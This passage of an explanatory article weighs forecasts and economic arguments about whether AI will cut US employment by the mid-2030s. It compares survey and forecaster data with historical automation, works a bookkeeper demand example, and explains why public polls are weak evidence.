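| Forecasters (Metaculus) | Change in US employment, 2025 to 2035 | Median of −4% |
| Economists (Kent Clark Center) | Substantial rise in unemployment over ten years because of AI | 9% agree, 25% disagree, almost two-thirds uncertain |
| Economists (Indeed Hiring Lab) | Effect of AI on US employment over one year | 52% expect a drag, 35% a gain, 13% no effect |
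| Economists (Forecasting Research Institute) | Labor force participation in 2030 | Small decline, or 59.1% with rapid AI progress |

### Will new work replace the old?

People have repeatedly expected machines to cause lasting mass unemployment. In 1978 the BBC broadcast a documentary about microprocessors, which it said would "cost millions of jobs". Decades earlier, farms had begun to produce more food with far fewer workers, and most of the displaced workers found other jobs.

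One reason is that technology creates new occupations. Brookings cites Autor and colleagues (2024), who found that new kinds of work from 1940 to 2018 added to employment, especially when the technology helped workers do more. Larry Samuelson, a Yale economist on the Kent Clark Center's panel, expects AI to eliminate many types of jobs and create many new ones, as earlier innovations did.

Another reason is that cheaper products attract more customers. The number of workers a business needs depends on how much people buy and how much work each unit takes:

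workers = units sold × work per unit

Suppose 100 bookkeepers prepare 1,000 reports a month, and AI halves the work in each report. If customers still want 1,000 reports, the business needs 50 bookkeepers. If lower prices raise demand to 1,500, it needs 75, and if demand rises to 2,500, it needs 125. The number of bookkeepers grows only if demand more than doubles. Even if it does not, customers who save money on reports can spend it on something else and create work there.

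The opposing argument is that AI could break this pattern by learning the new work too. A farm worker replaced by a tractor could move to a factory because the tractor could not do factory work. If AI can prepare a report with no human help, greater demand for reports will not restore bookkeepers' jobs. Bookkeepers also can't count on moving to a new occupation if AI can do that work more cheaply as soon as it appears. Among the groups Tawil describes, "the alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade.

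The history of automation is weak evidence against this argument, because no earlier machine could do most kinds of work. A better reply is that people may keep some advantages. Many jobs include a part that only a person can do, and the job survives as long as that part does. Customers may also prefer a human. Studies rate teachers as highly exposed to AI, but Metaculus forecasters expect their number to decline only mildly because parents and schools want people in classrooms. Shortages of chips and electricity could also limit how much work AI does, however capable it is.

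A forecast for 2036 depends as much on how fast AI displaces workers as on what AI can do. Another group, which Tawil calls "the patient", expects the displacement to take several decades or longer. Businesses need time to reorganize, and even obsolete jobs can take years to disappear. One professional forecaster on Metaculus points out that the number of workers processing photographic film took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015. Another forecaster thinks new jobs and rising demand will offset many of the losses until 2030, but no longer will by 2035 because AI will have improved so much.

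That forecaster's distinction is a reasonable way to reconcile the two arguments. The historical pattern is a good guide while AI does only parts of jobs, but it becomes a poor one as AI takes over whole jobs, including newly created ones. Rapid progress in 2026 has made it more likely that this will happen before 2036.

### What the public's expectation is evidence of

The survey is good evidence that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but their expectation is weak evidence that it will. The 79% is the share of respondents who chose "decrease", not the probability of a decrease. If everyone thought there was a 60% chance of fewer jobs, all of them could choose "decrease", and the poll would show 100%.

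A large group sometimes predicts better than most of its members because their separate mistakes cancel out. This works less well when many of them get their information from the same place. If millions of Americans read the same reports of AI layoffs, they may all make the same mistake, and surveying more of them would not correct it.

In 2017, 73% of Americans expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, and the country has gained millions of jobs since. They may still be right, because the question had no time limit and AI's effect on jobs may come later. The first ten-year period in the Bentley-Gallup survey ends in 2033, so its predictions can't be fully checked yet.

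Even people inside companies have overestimated how soon AI would reduce employment. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Still, 39% expected a reduction in the following year. The earlier overestimate is a reason to be cautious about predictions of fast job losses, though it doesn't show that ten-year predictions are wrong.

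Expectations can also affect the job market. Metaculus forecasters think fewer Americans will earn four-year degrees by 2035, partly because students will doubt that degrees in fields AI can automate lead to jobs. If enough students avoid a field for that reason, employers in that field could have too few workers even if AI replaces fewer people than the students expected.
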